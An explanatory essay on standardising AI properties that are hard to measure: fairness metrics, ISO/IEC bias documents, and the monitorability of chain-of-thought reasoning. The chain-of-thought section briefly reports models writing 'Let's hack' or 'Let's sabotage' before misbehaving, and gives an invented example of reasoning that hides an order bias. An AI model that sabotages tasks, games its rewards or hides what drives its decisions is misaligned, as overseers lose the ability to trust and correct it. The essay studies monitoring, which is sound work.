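# Can standards bodies codify a property that researchers cannot yet measure reliably? Fairness metrics and the legibility of AI reasoning

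## What does a standard fix, and when is a measurement reliable enough to put in one?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets terms, methods or requirements for common use. Familiar standards specify paper sizes and screw threads. In artificial intelligence, standards bodies face requests for rules on properties that are much harder to define and measure. One is fairness, roughly whether a system treats groups of people as it should. A newer one is whether people can read and rely on the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers infer both properties from indicators because they cannot observe them directly. Social scientists call such a property a construct.

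Whether a standards body can codify a construct before researchers can measure it well depends a good deal on what goes into the standard and what is wrong with the measurement.

### Three standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, does research on measurement and publishes voluntary guidance. NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory agency", so its guidance binds no one by itself. The agency's current overview page, NIST's *Super intelligence*, also lists support for international standards that are "voluntary and market-driven". (The title follows an executive order of September 2026, which directed NIST to adopt the term; older documents on the same work say "AI".)

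The international body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, run jointly. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its programme covers the entire AI ecosystem, from data and testing to ethical concerns. The committee's chair, Wael William Diab, says countries take part on the principle of "one country one vote", so its documents have to satisfy countries with quite different laws. Besides full standards, it issues lighter documents, some of which only provide information.

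CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up their joint committee JTC 21 in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's job is to adopt international standards where they exist, including those from SC 42, and to write European standards that support EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, including accuracy, human oversight and the quality of datasets. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers.

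### Five things a standard can fix

Everyone knows roughly what "hot" means on a hot sauce label, but people still get unpleasant surprises. Suppose a committee sets out to write a standard for hotness.

The committee could begin by defining its terms. It might define "heat" as the burning that chilli compounds cause in the mouth, excluding temperature and the sharpness of vinegar. The members can agree on this before anyone has measured heat, as long as they share enough of the concept to say what it covers. The definition is useful immediately, because people who disagree about heat will be disagreeing about the same thing.

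The committee might next specify a test method, the procedure that produces a number. In one method, five trained tasters sip increasingly diluted sauce until most of them no longer feel a burn. In another, a laboratory measures the concentration of the chilli compounds and calculates the heat from that. Before the committee adopts either method, it should have evidence that different laboratories using it get similar numbers for the same bottle, and that those numbers are related to the heat eaters feel.

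A pass threshold is more demanding still, because it is subject to every fault of the test method and also needs a justified limit. Suppose a standard allows the word "mild" only below 1,000 units. The method has to work well around 1,000 in particular, and the spread between laboratories has to be small compared with the differences that matter. Somebody also has to know why the limit should be 1,000 and not 500 or 3,000.

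The committee could fix a process and set no numbers. Each maker would have to put someone in charge of heat, taste every batch, keep records and act on complaints. Makers could use different tests, provided each had some rough way of noticing a bad batch. But a maker could follow the whole procedure and still sell a sauce that hurts. EN 18286, the first standard that CEN and CENELEC published in support of the AI Act, is of this type. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, including its governance, documentation and control of the product's life cycle.

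Finally, the standard could require the label to disclose which test the maker used, what it found and how far the results varied. Disclosure is useful even when measurement is immature, because a reader who sees "five tasters, 800 to 1,400 units" can judge how much to trust the result. Comparing sauces is harder, because if one maker reports tasters' ratings and another reports a chemical test, the labels don't show which sauce is hotter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests designed to provoke AI systems into misbehaving, argues that anyone who compares things through measurements needs those measurements to be highly valid.

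Real standards often mix these ingredients. A property may be ready for an agreed vocabulary years before it is ready for a threshold.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. A measurement can easily have one without the other. Suppose a sauce has a true heat of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two graders each score it five times.

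| Grader | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 45, 75, 55, 70, 55 | 60 | about 11 |

Grader A gives redder sauces higher marks, so A's scores are perfectly reliable but measure the wrong thing. Grader B does taste the sauce, and B's scores are right on average, but they vary with the time of day and what B ate beforehand.

More measurement helps only B. If B's errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of about 11/√*n*, or roughly 5 after five tastings and 2 after twenty-five. A thousand scores from A still average 80. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding the square of the systematic error to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. That gives 20² + 0 = 400 for A and 0 + 120 = 120 for B, so B is the better grader even on a single tasting. If a sauce that scores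 above 65 must carry a warning, A gets this bottle wrong every time, while B gets it wrong in two tastings out of five.

Someone who saw only the scores and did not know about the 60 would probably hire A. This is a problem for a standards committee because it can check reliability from the scores alone, by repeating the test. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, lists the usual checks: whether results hold over time, whether different versions of the test agree, whether its parts measure the same concept, and whether different raters agree.

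The validity of a measurement has to be argued for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to judge other models' output, sets out seven components of validity that the researchers Jacobs and Wallach had described. Several are easy to try on Grader A. For example, we can check whether its scores correlate with other measures of heat, and whether they predict things that should follow from heat, such as how much water people drink afterwards. A would fail both checks if the test included a pale but very hot sauce. Another component, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the scores. A maker could get a lower score from A just by changing the sauce's colour. This matters more for a standard than for a research paper, because the purpose of a standard is to get people to use it.

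### What "cannot yet measure reliably" means

In everyday use, the phrase covers failures of validity as well as reliability. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, offers a way to sort these failures. It distinguishes the loose background concept, the explicit definition researchers extract from it, the instrument they build to that definition, and the measurements it produces. Failures can occur at each step, and four signs show that a measurement is still immature.

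If a property such as fairness has no agreed definition, two teams can both report a score for it and have measured different things. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's centre for AI standards, that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". One of their examples is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on a test of accuracy at answering maths problems. Even if the accuracy result is correct, the claim about reasoning may not follow from it.

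People can also agree on the definition while reasonable methods give different results. A creamy sauce might score high on the chemical test and low with the tasters, because fat dulls the burn. Both methods are defensible, but they rank the bottles differently. Keller and colleagues list how to resolve conflicts between the results of different AI tests among the open questions.

A small change in the wording of the questions, or in the AI system that marks the answers, can change a model's score. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, measured how well one AI model, acting as a monitor, could detect properties of another model's behaviour. When a weak monitor used more computation, the strong model it was watching scored as more monitorable, although the strong model had not changed. The score therefore depends on both the model and its monitor, and means little without a description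 of both.

The last sign is the lack of a ground truth, an independent answer to check the measurement against. The sauce had a true heat of 60 only because we assumed it did. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an online post about tests of this kind, reports that researchers often struggle to tell from a model's output whether it misbehaved. They use rules of thumb instead, which mislabel some cases, and those errors carry over into the estimate of how good the monitor is.

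A committee can address some of these problems by itself, by writing a definition and specifying the tester down to the exact monitor and settings. But specifying the tester only produces agreement, which Grader A already had. Where sound methods conflict or nobody knows the right answer, a written standard can't replace the missing research.

### The chain of thought

Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length, in a text called a chain of thought, before they act or reply. The simplest form of this training rewards only the final answer, so it does not directly favour reasoning that people can follow.

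A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can still be necessary for solving a task. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and to produce each token it passes information through a fixed stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only up this stack, so to use a late result as the start of a new step, the model has to write something and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on sufficiently hard tasks these models must use the chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. The paper adds that people can by default understand the chain of thought, since models learn from human writing and tend to use words as humans do. The need for working memory follows from the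 architecture, but the readable language is a habit, and the paper warns that further training could erode it.

Three properties of this text are easy to confuse. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the chain of thought, which private shorthand or gibberish would prevent. Faithfulness is whether the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor, human or automated, can tell from what a model writes and does whether it is misbehaving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the word in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) for whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor.

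An invented case shows the difference. An employer gives a model two job applications, Reed's first and Marsh's second, and asks which is stronger. The model writes:

> The post involves managing a budget. Reed ran one for three years, while Marsh has worked longer overall but never managed one. Reed is the stronger applicant.

Anyone can follow this reasoning. The employer then submits the same two applications with Marsh's on top, and the model chooses Marsh, explaining just as clearly that long experience outweighs a skill people pick up in a month. The model prefers whichever application came first in ninety of a hundred such pairs. The order largely determines the choice, but the text never mentions it, so the trace is legible but unfaithful.

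Whether the model is monitorable depends on what the monitor can see and which behaviour it is meant to detect. A monitor will miss the bias if it reads only one trace but catch it if it also sees the swapped run. The same model might be easy to monitor for another offence, such as copying the applicants' files to an outsider. If that took many steps, the model might well have to write down its plan. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before doing so, and argue that a chain of thought can be a useful safety layer even if it doesn't show all of the model's reasoning.

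### Freezing and leverage

A reasoning-legibility standard would address whether people can read a model's written reasoning and rely on it, and it might cover any of the three properties. There are two competing predictions about what would happen if a standards body wrote one now.

One risk is that a standard keeps a flawed metric in use. A metric goes into the document because it is the best available. Companies then build tools around it, auditors learn it, and other rules refer to it, so it stays in use after researchers have found its flaws. With written reasoning, there is also a risk that developers would train the text itself to score well, which could make it easier to read but less informative. Korbak and colleagues caution that training directly on the chain of thought might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

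The other expectation is that a standard will influence how developers build models. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, also advises against training the text to "look nice", yet it calls for standardised tests of clarity, coherence and faithfulness that would yield "a concrete score". Developers would publish the score and weigh it when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. They might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. On this view, delay is also risky, because legible reasoning is a by-product of how developers currently build models, and they could lose it before anyone has perfected a way to measure it.

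## Why could nobody agree on one measure of fairness?

Standards bodies faced the same choice with fairness some years earlier, but in that case they had too many metrics. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report, names four in its chapter on assessment: demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality. Each is a formula that compares how a system treats different groups, and each seems like something a fair system should satisfy, but usually no useful system can satisfy all four.

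### The formulas

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which patients to send for a biopsy. To check the tool, the hospital runs it on 100 patients from each of two groups and biopsies everyone to find out who is ill. The biopsies show that 50 patients in group A and 20 in group B are ill. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the tool's right answers and its mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
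|---|---|---|
| Ill and referred (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Ill but not referred (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy but referred (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy and not referred (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |

All the fairness measures come from these eight numbers.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients referred | 0.50 | 0.20 |
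| Equality of opportunity | Share of ill patients referred (true positive rate) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predictive equality | Share of healthy patients referred (false positive rate) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | Both the true and the false positive rate | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.05 |
| Predictive parity | Share of referred patients who are ill (precision) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row shows a fifth measure, predictive parity, which requires that referred patients be equally likely to be ill in both groups. The tool satisfies it. The tool also satisfies equality of opportunity, because it misses a fifth of the ill patients in each group, but it fails the other three measures.

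Demographic parity requires the same referral rate in both groups. If ill patients have the same chance of referral in both groups, and healthy patients do too, then the group with more illness will have a higher referral rate. The two groups' rates can match only if the tool refers ill and healthy patients equally often, which makes it useless.

### Why the false positive rates can't match

The hospital might still hope to adjust the tool until the false positive rates matched, while keeping the precision at 0.8 and the miss rate at 0.2. It can't, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Call the share of a group that is ill its base rate, *p*. The tool catches a fraction (1 − miss rate) of the ill patients. At a precision of 0.8, every four correct referrals come with one false one, and in general each correct referral comes with (1 − precision)/precision false ones. Dividing the false referrals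 by the number of healthy patients gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The false positive rate for group A is (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B it is (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05. Group A has more ill patients to detect, so it gets more false alarms, and these are spread over fewer healthy patients.

The hospital could make the rates equal, but the tool would get worse in another way. The hospital could loosen the tool in group B until 16 of the 80 healthy patients got a biopsy. Both rates would then be 0.20, but only half the referrals in group B would be right. Or it could tighten the tool in group A to bring the rate down to 0.05, but to keep the precision at 0.8, the tool would have to miss 40 of the 50 ill patients.

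In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates had been equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

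Many tools give a probability and leave the decision to someone else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for these tools. It set three conditions: a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, the average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who turn out negative. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to human judges and doctors.

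The conflict is mild when the groups have similar base rates. If 50% of group A and 48% of group B were ill, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and about 0.185, and few people would object. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

A better tool also helps, but it doesn't remove the disparity. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the hospital's false positive rates would fall to 0.05 and 0.0125. Far fewer healthy people would have a needless biopsy, but those in group A would still be four times as likely to have one. When precision and miss rates are the same for both groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates.

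### A conflict between values

The hospital already knows the error rates exactly, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't help. It has to decide whose complaint counts for more. A doctor who reads a referral wants it to indicate the same chance of disease whatever the patient's group, which is predictive parity. But a healthy patient in group A can reasonably object to facing four times the risk of a needless biopsy.

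Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute over COMPAS, which seemed to be about formulas, was about what fairness is, because the formulas expressed different ideas of it. They call such disagreements "debates about values" and worry that the mathematics hides the choice between these ideas from the people it affects most, such as defendants.

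Some ideas of fairness can't be expressed in terms of a confusion matrix. One is that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, whatever their group. But people disagree about which similarities matter, so this idea only replaces a disagreement about fairness with one about similarity. Other ideas require a fair procedure or a remedy for past injustice, and comparing error rates within a single system can't capture either.

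The choice of measure also depends on how the system is used. Chouldechova says demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may favour equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. So even a committee that agreed on values might want different measures for different systems.

### Filling in the table

If the hospital settles on equality of opportunity, it then has to measure that property on real patients, which is harder than calculating it from the invented table.

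The hospital in the example biopsied everyone. Real organisations rarely know the true outcome for the people they turned away, so they use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one they care about. Suppose the hospital relied on past diagnoses, and ten of the 80 "healthy" patients in group B were ill but had never seen a specialist. If the tool referred none of them, it missed 14 of the 30 ill patients in group B, a miss rate of 0.47, but the hospital would still calculate 0.20 from its records.

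Jacobs and Wallach describe real cases. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and fail to arrest some guilty ones. US health systems used models that predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black patients with the same needs had cost less, partly because they had less access to care, and in one system they made up only 18% of the patients the model selected for extra help. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that was meant to predict academic success but was better at predicting race. Training methods intended to make such models fair did not fix this.

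The hospital also needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to use people's own reports, but often nobody has asked for them. An auditor might guess from names instead. If the guesses put a random fifth of the patients in the wrong group, the false positive rates in the example would appear to be about 0.16 and 0.07, a gap of about 9 percentage points instead of the true 15. Guesses that were wrong more often for some kinds of people could distort the result in other ways.

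The problem is worse in small groups. If the hospital divided the healthy patients in group B by age and sex into four sets of 20, it would expect one false positive in each. By chance, over a third of such sets would have none, for a measured rate of zero, and about a quarter would have two or more, for a rate of at least 0.10. Yet the tool's true false positive rate would be the same in every set.

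Dividing people into more groups also makes a large gap more likely by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that they had overlooked this in an early draft of their own work. They had given language models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. They compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the gap between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and took it for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost all of the ratio came from comparing six groups with only two runs. After the correction, across four models and 7,909 decisions, they found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men scored lowest.

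### Bias tests for language models

With a general-purpose language model there is often no single decision to put in a confusion matrix, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that produce a bias score. If the benchmarks measured the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning benchmarks mostly ranked the models similarly, but bias benchmarks often did not, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for gender bias on other benchmarks, so the format of the test seemed to matter more than its subject.

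One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a commercial model. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say John because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its bias score just by building a more capable model.

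The way a question is asked also affects the result. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. When they worded a question in three equivalent ways, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average, compared with 6.3% when they repeated the same wording three times. Rewording hardly changed the models' ranking, but changing the type of task did, with nine of the 28 pairs of models swapping places at least once across four formats.

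A buyer will care more about whether a benchmark predicts how a model behaves in use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested this for gender and occupation with nine models. The standard test measured how likely a model was to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The models also wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to enter each of 40 occupations, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores had no significant correlation with bias in these longer texts, so using them to pick the least biased model would have worked no better than picking at random. The three realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, so replacing the standard test with bedtime stories would not have solved the problem.

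Nine models are not many, and Lum and colleagues looked at only one kind of bias. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar result. Models' scores on tests of sexism and racism designed for people had weak or even negative correlations with their behaviour in other tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), however, reports mixed results from earlier research, with some studies finding a stronger link between a model's underlying bias and its behaviour when users steer it with prompts. Some bias tests probably predict behaviour in some uses, but a standard that named one benchmark for every use would have little support.

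### Can fairness be automated?

Some legal scholars doubt that any formula could measure fairness, even with perfect data. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) examines how European courts decide discrimination cases. The courts have no fixed test and decide in each case which people to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large a difference has to be before it needs justifying.

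The right comparison for judging fairness is hard to write down in advance. Suppose a firm hires 100 people, 28 of them women, in a town where half the workforce is female. If women were 30% of the applicants, the firm appears to have chosen fairly. If its advertisements put women off applying, the town's workforce is the better comparison and the firm looks much worse. A program can calculate both differences, but to choose between them someone has to judge what the firm is responsible for. Davis and Schmidt (2025) raise a related difficulty for standards in *Standardised bias?*. Concerns about bias vary so much between uses that a general standard may be too vague to guide anyone, and a detailed one may not fit the variety of systems and social values.

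But a court still needs evidence, and companies that choose their own statistic will probably choose one that flatters them. Wachter and her co-authors accept this and propose a common statistic as a starting point. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people a system rejects than of those it accepts, among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. A judge or an auditor could compare these figures between firms or over several years to decide what to investigate. The US four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, can serve as a similar first check.

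The figure is useful as evidence, but a rule that made it a pass mark would settle in advance questions that courts leave open.

### Disputed goals and young science

Some of these problems arise because the science is young, and researchers can fix them with more work. Gan and colleagues compared two ways of using 200 questions to test each model. When all 200 used one template, the bias score differed from the score over the whole set of conditions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the same number of questions were spread at random over many templates and tasks, the error fell to 1.9 points. Better records of outcomes and larger samples would also help.

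The hospital cannot determine by experiment whether to equalise precision or false positive rates. People who agree on every number can still disagree about that, because they disagree about the goal. Someone with the authority to choose has to do so, and a committee will not settle the question by waiting for better measurements.

A committee can't always tell which kind of problem it has. When two bias benchmarks rank models differently, one may be faulty, or both may be sound measures of different things that people call bias. Desai and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which is true until the benchmarks' makers say precisely what each is meant to measure.

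## How did ISO/IEC write fairness documents without choosing a metric?

SC 42, the international AI committee, has published two general documents on bias and fairness without choosing a metric. The 2021 document lists several metrics and imposes no requirements. The 2024 document requires an organisation to choose its own metrics and record its reasons. The committee could avoid choosing one because ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, some of which impose no requirements.

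### Four kinds of document

The Directives, a rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) revised effective October 2026, cover all four kinds. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Bodies that commit to active work in a committee are its participating members (P-members), and their votes count most.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish | First review | Does it lapse? |
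|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | No | Simple majority of P-members voting | Within 5 years | No |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority of P-members voting | Within 6 years | Yes, after 6 years at most |
| Technical specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Within 5 years | No |
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Within 5 years | No |

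Suppose 30 P-members vote. A technical report needs 16 votes in favour, and a technical specification needs 20. An International Standard also needs 20, but other national bodies can vote on it too. If ten of them do, there are 40 votes in all, and no more than ten can be negative. If ten P-members vote no, one more negative vote from any national body would defeat the draft. An International Standard normally has to pass this vote twice, first as an enquiry draft and then as a final draft.

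A technical report can't contain recommendations, so a country that dislikes one of the metrics in it loses little by letting it be published. A technical specification is for subjects "still under development", or for draft standards that have failed to win enough votes. Two technical specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. A publicly available specification is for urgent market needs. SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, was not allowed to use this type until October 2026.

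Only the publicly available specification has a fixed lifespan, after which the committee must convert it into something else or withdraw it. That limit is six years. The other three have a "stability date", at most five years after first publication, by which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, and the committee can confirm a document repeatedly. A technical specification on an immature subject could therefore stand unchanged for 17 years with only one confirmation. The previous rules for JTC 1 were stricter, with a review within three years and a recommended lifespan of six. The committee can still revise a document at any time, and it is supposed to set the stability date according to how mature the subject is, but it doesn't have to choose an early one. The new review system starts in May 2027, according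 to *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a circular to ISO's members.

Work in progress has tighter time limits than finished documents. ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that doesn't reach its approval stage within 36 months, although a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, doesn't count toward the limit, so a committee can test whether a measurement is reliable without using up its allotted time.

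### A list of metrics

SC 42 began with a technical report, TR 24027, published in November 2021. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". The definition is deliberately neutral, since a system that sorts loan applications has to treat some differently from others. ISO/IEC gives examples of bias with good, neutral and bad effects: a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for past underrepresentation, a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants but avoids both equally well, and a voice assistant that fails to understand people with speech impairments.

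The committee uses the word "fairness" for the outcome and its possible effect on society. It describes fair treatment as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Countries with very different laws can accept this because each can supply its own norms and idea of what is unjust. But nobody can calculate anything from it, because an auditor would first have to know which discrimination is unjust, and people disagree about that.

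Clause 7 of the technical report describes the four metrics that a useful system usually can't satisfy together, and adds a section on others. Because the document is a technical report, an organisation can use one, all or none of these metrics without violating it.

### What the 2024 specification requires

The second document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, is a technical specification titled *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). It applies to systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. The wording discussed here comes from the final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote between June and September 2024. Clause 5.1.6, on acceptance criteria, differs by only a few words in the published version.

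Suppose a lender called Alder suspects that its loan approval system treats younger applicants worse than older ones. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so Alder looks for the sentences with "shall".

Before any testing, clause 5.1.6 requires Alder to decide what tolerances it will accept for "functional correctness", the degree to which the system gives correct results. Alder might decide that, among applicants who would repay, the refusal rates for younger and older people may differ by at most 5 percentage points. It must document why it chose this limit and how the limit relates to the system's intended use, for example small consumer loans in one country. The criteria must be testable, and those that concern the system's outputs must be numerical. The draft gives the example of a maximum false positive or false negative rate. If correctness differs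 between groups, Alder must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

Under clause 5.3.3, Alder must test the model and then the whole system, since bias can also come from how it prepares data or from the screen that shows loan officers the result. It must keep its test data separate from the training data. It then has to compare correctness across groups "using appropriate metrics", decide whether any differences are acceptable under its own criteria, and document why it chose those metrics. The draft refers to clause 7 of TR 24027 for appropriate metrics. Finally, Alder must try extreme inputs for each group at risk, such as a 19-year-old with a very high income.

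To run the comparison, Alder needs to know who belongs to which group. In the draft's credit scoring example, a lender can train its system without gender or first names and still keep gender as separate data for testing.

Alder tests its system on 200 past loans whose outcomes it knows.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would repay and approved | 72 | 54 |
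| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Would default but approved | 10 | 8 |

The system refuses 10% of good payers in each group, so Alder passes its own test. An auditor checking Alder against the two clauses could still find fault with some things, but not others.

| What the auditor finds | Can the auditor fail Alder? |
|---|---|
| Alder set the 5-point limit after it saw the results | Yes, the limit has to come first |
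| The limit was "no serious difference" | Yes, it needs a number |
| Alder reported only its overall accuracy | Yes, it has to compare groups |
| Alder never wrote down why it chose to compare refusals of good payers | Yes |
| The limit was 20 points, with a page of reasons | Probably not. Tolerances must be "appropriate", but the draft has no figure to hold them to |
| Half of the older defaulters got a loan, but only a fifth of the younger ones | No, Alder chose a different metric |
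| The stakeholders said they were not satisfied | No, they only have to indicate whether they are |

The clauses are also vague about what happens if the system misses Alder's target. Neither forbids Alder from using the system, although another clause requires organisations to treat the bias risks they identify. Alder might also raise the limit from 5 points to 15 and test again. The auditor would see the change in the records, but the clauses don't clearly rule it out.

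The draft also leaves a gap for groups that Alder can't identify. It requires lenders to attach group membership to training data only "if the group is identifiable from the available data". If Alder has never recorded ethnicity and can't infer it, the lender must still consider that ethnic groups may be at risk, but an auditor would struggle to fail Alder for having no figures on them.

### Two lenders who both comply

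Birch, a competitor, has the same kind of applicants but defines fairness differently. A loan harms someone who can't repay it, so Birch wants younger and older people who would default to be equally likely to get one. This metric, predictive equality, is also on the committee's list. Birch sets its limit in advance, gives its reasons and tests its system on the same 200 loans.

| | Alder: older / younger | Birch: older / younger |
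|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused | 10% / 10% | 5% / 30% |
| Defaulters approved | 50% / 20% | 25% / 25% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82% / 86% | 91% / 72% |

Each lender passes its own test and would badly fail the other's, yet both can comply with TS 12791. A young applicant with a good record should clearly go to Alder, but she wouldn't learn that from the lenders' compliance.

The duty to explain differences helps a little. Birch would have trouble leaving out that it makes the right decision for 91% of older applicants but only 72% of younger ones. Alder's overall figures are close together, so it could easily leave out its much larger gap among defaulters. The lenders owe their explanation to "relevant stakeholders", not to the public.

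SC 42 was right not to settle the argument between Alder and Birch, which is about values.

The design also lets Alder adopt a better metric without waiting for a committee to vote. The written record still constrains a lender somewhat, because a lender that has to name its metric and its limit before testing can't run five comparisons and report the one that looks best.

The freedom to choose a metric is slightly limited, because the draft cites the 2021 edition of the technical report for appropriate metrics. A cautious lender will probably pick from that list, since nobody is likely to question a metric that SC 42 has described. If the committee improved the list, TS 12791 would still cite the old edition until someone amended the reference.

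SC 42 could have made the two lenders comparable without choosing a metric by requiring each to report the full confusion matrix for every group, as in Alder's table of 200 loans. Anyone could then calculate whichever metric they cared about. The draft's chapter on techniques comes close to this. It suggests "suites of metrics and disaggregated metrics" to get a fuller picture and avoid gaming, but only as an option.

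The committee also seems to have had doubts about measurement. The specification's clause on data sources describes quantitative assessment of unwanted bias as "not usually tractable", yet clause 5.1.6 requires numerical criteria for outputs. The two are compatible if the numbers aren't presented as a complete measure of bias. Alder can measure the gap between two refusal rates quite well, but that gap may not be all of its system's bias.

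### The benchmarks in the draft

For generative AI systems, which produce text or images, the last paragraph of the draft's clause 5.3.3 instead calls for testers to "employ benchmarks" and gives three examples: BBQ, Winogender and Real Toxicity Prompts. This is odd because the specification covers only classification and regression. The sentence on benchmarks contains neither "shall" nor "should", so it is unclear how binding it is.

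The evidence on BBQ has since become less favorable, because Desai and colleagues' comparison suggests that a company can improve its BBQ score just by building a model that reasons better.

Winogender uses short sentences about people in various occupations to test whether a model interprets pronouns according to gender stereotypes. Lum and colleagues found that a different short test of gender and occupation did not predict bias in longer texts, which is some reason for caution about Winogender, though the result may not carry over. Real Toxicity Prompts gives a model the beginning of a sentence, and a separate classifier scores how toxic the continuation is, so the score depends on both the classifier and the model. The score also doesn't measure unequal treatment, because a model could be equally toxic toward every group.

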